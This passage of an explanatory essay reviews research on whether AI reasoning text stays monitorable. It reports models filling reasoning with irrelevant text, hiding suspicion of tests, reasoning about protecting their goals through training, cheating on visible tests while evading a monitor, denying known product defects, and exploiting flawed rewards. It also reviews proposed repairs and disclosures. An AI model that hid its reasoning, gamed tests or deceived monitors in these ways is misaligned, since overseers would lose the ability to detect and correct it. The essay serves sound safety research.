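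Two examples in the card show that control can mean quite different things. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text discussing whether to obey, and then didn't. Astra complied from the first word, and its odd-looking text still contained a complete, readable calculation, so a monitor would lose little. In the other, the models had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. A monitor reading that text would learn nothing from it about how Astra reached the answer.

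The trivia example was possible because Astra could answer without writing anything down, so a high score doesn't show that a model can hide reasoning it needs to write. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in tests that pushed it to do so, but saw no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write. The score also measures whether a model can follow such an instruction from a user, not whether it would disguise its reasoning for its own purposes.

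### Why did control increase?

The increase may be due to Astra's greater capability, a difference in its design, or something in its training that shaped its reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating in September. It reported that the increase was associated with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It was quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible, and fairly confident that the reasoning had not been directly graded to any significant extent.

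The link with unwritten reasoning supports the first explanation. A model that doesn't depend on its text to reason is freer to control the text's form, and can even fill it with something irrelevant. OpenAI's November study of monitorability across the model lifecycle tied unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, which would make greater control a by-product of general progress. But OpenAI also observed that Astra's control rose particularly during reinforcement learning, after pretraining. Better pretraining may have made the rise possible, but something in the later training must have caused it, which fits the November study's finding on reinforcement learning.

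Reinforcement learning reduced control in the March study, but that model was trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style is not rewarded. Astra was presumably trained on far more kinds of task. If some of them rewarded close attention to instructions, that skill might have carried over to its reasoning, but OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to tell whether it did.

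Reports that Astra is a looped transformer support the suspicion that its architecture is responsible. The timing suggests the architecture isn't the whole explanation, because the model's control rose during reinforcement learning while its design stayed the same. A new design could still have affected how much the model gained from that training. OpenAI's denial carries some weight because the company can compare designs internally, but outsiders can't check it.

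OpenAI's statement concerns direct grading, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of training pressure. Pressure on the output could still affect the reasoning. A model could also pick up habits from a predecessor whose reasoning graders had seen, because developers sometimes train new models on text written by older ones. Redwood Research raises this as a separate concern. The public evidence is most consistent with a combination of greater capability and some effect of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't identify which part of that training was responsible. The cause matters because a developer could remove a faulty grader from the next run but would not want to give up better pretraining.

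### The participant who guesses the purpose

Some models now write down guesses like those Orne's participants made about an experiment's purpose. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. When OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 past coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's responses in its own scenarios, and in 50.6% at the model's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

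A participant's guess about an experiment affects what they do during the session, but a model's guess during training can have a longer effect, because the update reinforces whatever the model did as a result. In October 2026, Apollo reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. The nearest human equivalent would be a participant who knows that the study will determine how they are retrained and chooses their answers accordingly.

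GLM-5.3 at least wrote its guess down. Orne found that participants often keep such guesses to themselves, and a model may do so too. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning this in its reasoning. Fewer remarks about being tested could therefore mean that models suspected tests less often or that they had stopped mentioning their suspicions.

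### One text, several histories

Readers often have only the reasoning text, and very different training can produce the same text. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, with no instruction to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. In a test about health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Models trained with a tight length target had done much the same with colleagues' opinions. Such text could result from a direct penalty on admitting outside influence, spillover from training the output to sound impartial, or a capable model not needing to think about the opinion in writing, and a reader can't tell which from the argument alone.

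This is why possible monitoring matters even where no penalty was applied. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 responses, and its reasoning never looks suspicious in the other 9,900. If nothing in training discouraged admissions, the misbehaviour might be visible in the reasoning in 90 of the 100 cases. The other 10 would be among 9,910 clean-looking texts, so about 0.1% of clean-looking texts would accompany misbehaviour. If training did penalise admissions, the misbehaviour might be visible in only 10 cases, leaving 90 among 9,990 clean-looking texts, or about 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a clean-looking text can be about nine times as likely to accompany misbehaviour when training penalised admissions.

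Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that admissions were penalised. The expected number of hidden cases is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26, so the risk for a clean text is about 0.26%. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that admissions were penalised, even though the reader considers it unlikely. The suspicion alone makes clean reasoning considerably weaker evidence, even if the model was never penalised. Reasoning that reveals misbehaviour loses much less of its value, because a penalty on admissions gives a model no reason to make false ones.

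Readers of a think-aloud study can check the published instructions to see what the researcher asked for and whether participants were paid for using particular words. To check a model in the same way, they would need a record of what its graders saw and, if it learned from text written by earlier models, what those models' graders saw. OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their own records were wrong only after releasing the models.

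## Can training restore the validity that training removed?

A developer who learns that training has made a model's reasoning less informative could keep all reward away from the reasoning text in future, or add training that rewards the text for being informative. The two policies conflict because the second puts optimization pressure on the text that the first protects.

### The case for each policy

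The main evidence for keeping reward away from reasoning text is the experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which penalising admissions of cheating eventually removed the admissions but not the cheating. The policy also keeps the monitor useful as a test. A clean verdict is some evidence of good behaviour if the monitor's verdicts are never used in training, but once the developer rewards clean verdicts, the model may just have learned what the monitor accepts.

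However, reasoning text can become less informative even if no grader reads it, because of flawed rewards for the answer, pressure on the output or documents about monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers should train for monitorability directly, as they already do for safe behaviour. Their proposed training stage would supplement the existing protections for reasoning text.

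Training a text to look valid can make it useless as evidence. If a developer rewards sentences such as "I chose C because the professor suggested it", the reward is enough to explain why the model writes them, so they no longer show that the suggestion affected its answer. Ribeiro restored accurate reports by rewarding children for accuracy, but could do so only with a record of which toys each child had used. Developers have no such record of a model's reasoning, so they have to reward agreement with something they can observe.

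### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues use the model's own output for this purpose. They treat a chain of thought as a representation, like the patterns of numbers that form inside a neural network as it learns a task. Training shapes a representation for a source task, and people may later reuse it for a different target task. For a chain of thought, the source task is to produce an output that earns reward, and the target task is to give a monitor information about that output. Reuse works if training on the source task happens to preserve the information the monitor needs, in a form the monitor can read. This would explain why monitoring succeeds in some tests and fails in others.

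Developers could train on the target task by rewarding reasoning that leads a monitor to the right verdict. But earlier work cited by Anwar and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from this. The approach also requires developers to know in advance which misbehaviour to look for. Anwar and colleagues instead reward mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt.

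The model makes *n* attempts at each prompt *x*, and each attempt has reasoning *z* and an output *o*. Attempt *i* earns

*r*ᵢ = (1 / |*o*ᵢ|) × [log *π*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *π*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

Here *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*) is the probability the model assigns to output *o* given prompt *x* and reasoning *z*, and |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when an attempt's own reasoning makes its output much more likely than the other attempts' reasoning does on average.

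Suppose a customer asks whether a product has a known defect, and the model answers "yes" in two of four attempts and "no" in the other two. If the reasoning is clear, each answer might have a probability of 0.9 after the two reasoning texts that lead to it and 0.1 after the other two, which averages 0.5. With base-2 logarithms and one-token answers, each attempt then scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the reasoning is only a reminder for the model to check its policy and respond accordingly, each answer might have a probability of 0.5 after each of the four texts, and each attempt then scores log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 bits.

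Training concentrates on the least informative texts. It caps the rewards of the top quarter in each group, so an already informative text gets no extra reward for becoming more informative. A version that rewarded average information gave lower monitorability in every comparison.

### Discouraging a private code

The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether a person could understand the text. If the reasoning always pointed to "yes" before the answer "no", and to "no" before the answer "yes", it would earn the same reward as honest reasoning. A model could also earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

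Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. They measure the change with the χ² divergence between the new model's output probabilities, *p*, and the starting model's, *q*:

χ² = Σ (*p* − *q*)² / *q*

Suppose the starting model answers "yes" 90% of the time after writing that the records confirm a defect. If the new model does so 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1 = 0.11. If it reverses the meaning and answers "yes" only 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1 = 7.1. The researchers set a budget of between 0.2 and 1, and training penalises divergence more heavily when it exceeds the budget. The small drift in this example stays within the budget, but the reversal far exceeds it and is penalised more heavily.

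This ties the meaning of the text to the starting model. If that model already used a private code, the constraint would help preserve it. The model can still write different reasoning under the constraint, which is how the text can improve.

### A score for coverage and legibility

Anwar and colleagues measured the results on hard questions with two ratings from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A language model scores each text from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily someone who speaks the user's language can follow the text. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the output appears in the text. Anwar and colleagues combine the two scores as √(legibility × coverage). A perfectly readable text with a coverage of 1 scores √(4 × 1) = 2, and one with no relevant reasoning scores 0.

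Emmons and colleagues say that the ratings do not measure faithfulness or resistance to deliberate evasion. A model that copied an answer from a hint and then wrote a complete derivation could score 4 on both, because the ratings measure whether a reader could use the text to reach the answer, not whether the model used it.

### Three repairs

The first model the researchers repaired was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model they had trained for 200 steps with a length penalty. On hard science questions, the new training regained 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It regained 42.4% on a broad set of exam questions and 23.6% on competition mathematics. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's raw scores. On the science questions, the score is 3.480 after compression in the main text and 3.465 after repair in an appendix, which would mean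 no recovery. They may come from different versions of the score, but the size of this recovery remains uncertain.

The other two repairs started from models that had learned to hide misbehaviour. The first was Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had trained on programming problems with a reward for passing visible tests and evading a monitor. The second was their reproduction of the model from Haskins and colleagues, which learned about monitoring from documents and denied product defects. The repair used no monitor, no labels for good or bad behaviour, and no reward for solving the task.

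| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the visible tests but failed others | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Share of those flawed programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates shows that about 85% of all programs contained undetected cheating before the repair and about 17% did afterwards. By the same calculation, undetected denials fell from about 34% of responses about defective products to about 2%. The result for denials is stronger, although their rate varied a lot between runs. In the programming task, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

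Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating programs, but it raised false alarms on 20.1% of the others, and only 20.7% of programs were correct. In the defect task, unconstrained training eliminated the denials. The constraint therefore has a drawback in some settings as well as its intended benefit.

The repair left the model with more control over the form of its reasoning than it had originally, and that control makes hiding easier. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the model could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. After adjustment for length, the original model complied 3.2% of the time and the compressed model 6.1%. After repair, the model complied 6.0% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the budget. The researchers reasonably conclude that their method adds little control, but the repaired model still complied roughly twice as often as the original.

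### Revealing or replacing

Training can make a model that cheats silently easier to monitor by getting it to disclose the cheating in its reasoning or to stop cheating. Anwar and colleagues call the first revelation and the second replacement. The reward doesn't favor either one, because in both cases the reasoning predicts the output. The result depends on what the starting model can already do. If it almost never writes openly about cheating but sometimes solves problems honestly, honest solutions are easier to reinforce.

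To find out which had happened in the programming task, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the damaged model and let it write the program. The damaged model succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning and 48.2% for the repaired model after the same reasoning. The damaged model could evidently already turn such reasoning into correct programs, so most of the improvement came from writing different reasoning, which is replacement. The monitor also did better on the remaining cheats, which suggests some revelation too.

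A developer would welcome replacement because it means less cheating, but it provides little evidence that the model would report honestly when it did misbehave. That evidence has to come from the remaining cases of misbehavior, which may differ from the ones that disappeared.

A more basic doubt is that text may predict the output without describing the reasoning. In all ten examples of repaired reasoning about defects that Anwar and colleagues print, the text states the answer before the model gives it, usually with "Final answer: yes". Such a line predicts the output almost perfectly without explaining it. But the examples also cite the internal records that support the answer, and the monitor flagged a denial only if the reasoning showed both knowledge of the defect and a plan to deny it. The text had therefore gained more than a statement of the answer, at least in this task.

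The researchers also tested whether the reasoning text affected the model's answers. They cut reasoning on the science questions at successive points, let the model continue many times from each, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such passages appeared in 41.9% of the original model's texts, 37.4% of the compressed model's texts before repair, and 41.9% after repair with the looser budget. The uncertainty ranges overlap so widely that this apparent full recovery could be due to chance.

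### Teaching a model to state its reward

In Yan and Hewitt's experiments with flawed rewards, models kept reasoning about the prompt while their outputs followed the reward. Their four-step remedy, reward description training, uses the rewards as the outside record.

1. During a first training run, the developer saves outputs to 50 questions every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Another language model reads the outputs to the five questions with the most varied rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
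3. The developer adds each description to the prompts of an untrained model and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
4. In a second run, half the attempts at each question include the description in the prompt. The developer removes it before updating the model, so that the model learns to write about the reward without the description.

The method needs no prior knowledge of the flaw. According to one description for the coding task, the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. After the second run, a model's reasoning included "We need to produce buggy solution".

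The gain depends on what the monitor has to detect. The average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37 when the monitor had to flag responses that actually misbehaved, and from 0.17 to 0.59 when it had to tell whether the model had trained on the flawed reward. The measures differ most in coding, where a model could try to pass only some tests and accidentally fail them all. A warning about that attempt is a false alarm under the first measure but correct under the second.

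The monitor caught 85% of misbehaviour, up from 18%, while the models still misbehaved in 79% of responses, down from 87%. The method therefore mostly exposed misbehaviour rather than preventing it. It also caused false alarms on models that had trained with the right reward. In the judging task, a fair reward led to a description that favoured a near tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor mistook the resulting reasoning for misconduct.

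These models state a hypothesis that another model wrote, so their words are only as accurate as that hypothesis. Choosing the description that raises reward gives some protection against error, but a partly correct description could also raise it. Yan and Hewitt gave the new reasoning to untrained models to test whether it could drive the behaviour. In coding, the new reasoning led to flawed programs 28 percentage points more often than the old reasoning. In the task with a word limit, both kinds led to overlong responses about equally often, although the aim was explicit only in the new kind. A developer who can obtain an accurate description might do better to fix the reward.

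### Training for faithfulness

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, check a model's reasoning against its answer to a changed question. They ask a question with and without an added cue, such as a user's opinion. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts its answer to the version without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say that the cue influenced it. Training then favours reasoning that allows correct predictions and discourages reasoning that doesn't.

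This is close to Ribeiro's reward for accuracy. A model that claims every cue influenced it will cause wrong predictions whenever the cue made no difference. The method also doesn't penalize the model for following a cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that most people would disapprove, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and answered no.

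Training raised the g-mean of the predictions by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the share of influenced answers that the second model identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to types of cue the model had not seen in training.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of influence. When a cue counted against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, whereas it rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option. Hase and Potts also trained models to make their answers to a wide range of related questions more predictable. Accuracy on this task rose by about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain did not come from the reasoning. They saw no transfer between this task and the cue tests.

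A developer would normally train for correct answers at the same time, but Hase and Potts did not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a set-up in which the two aims can conflict. Its arithmetic problems come with a professor's guess that is right three times out of four, so a model can often earn the reward for a correct answer by copying the guess without saying so.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether gains on one faithfulness measure carry over to others. Its framework, FaithMATE, samples several reasoning texts for each question, ranks them on one faithfulness test and trains the model on the best, or on the contrast between the best and the worst. The researchers then apply the other tests. Four of these alter the reasoning by cutting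 it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Another makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes.

Training on one of the four alterations improved the score on another in 45 of 72 combinations on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. We would expect about 36 if training had no effect on the other tests. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that the mistakes test rewards answers that change when the text changes, while the rewording test rewards answers that stay the same when only the wording changes. Training on the unlearning test improved other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

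Gains on one test often carry over to others, but not reliably enough for a developer to train on one and assume the rest will improve. Sun and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and models with at most eight billion parameters, so larger reasoning models might behave differently. Their results still suggest a way to reduce the risk that trained candour stops being evidence. A test used as a reward is no longer an independent check, but the developer can use a different test as the check. If the score rises on the trained test but not on the others, the model may have learned to pass that test without becoming more candid.

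### What a reader would need to know

Readers of a think-aloud study can use its published procedure to judge the reports, and another laboratory can repeat that procedure. Almost nobody outside a leading AI company can repeat the training of its models, so readers depend much more on what the company discloses.

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed five regular disclosures. Each tracks a condition that monitoring needs.

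| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs its written reasoning | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after post-training |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful acts that escape the monitor |
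| Reading the reasoning helps | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

Davies and Bearman compared these items with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish. All three fully disclosed the last item and partly disclosed the others, but their different tests make the companies hard to compare. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that disclosure doesn't prevent decline. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor but still released it.

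These disclosures mostly correspond to the results section of a think-aloud study and include little about the procedure. Davies and Bearman considered 21 possible disclosures and scored each out of 25. They gave optimization pressure on the reasoning top marks for informativeness but only 12 overall, because outsiders cannot verify it and companies consider it sensitive. Training aimed at monitorability came last, with 11. Reporting faithfulness before and after post-training would reveal some of the damage without exposing the method. But if the developer had trained on the same tests, the scores might improve even if the reasoning had not become more faithful.

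To judge a model's reasoning as they would a think-aloud report, readers would need at least these facts about its training:

- whether any grader saw the reasoning, in what share of training, and what it rewarded or penalised
- whether the model learned from text by earlier models, and what their graders saw
- how any length penalty worked, and how much it shortened the reasoning
- which kinds of content the developer penalised in the output
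- which flaws the developer found in the rewards, and how often the model exploited them
- whether the training data described monitors of the model's reasoning
- whether any stage rewarded informative reasoning, and which tests it used

The last item matters even if the training worked, because a reader has to know which test results to discount. Companies don't have to publish all of this. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as evaluators who work inside the company, access to raw reasoning and architecture. The same people could examine training records. They would have to inspect samples of what the graders received, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both been wrong about what theirs received.
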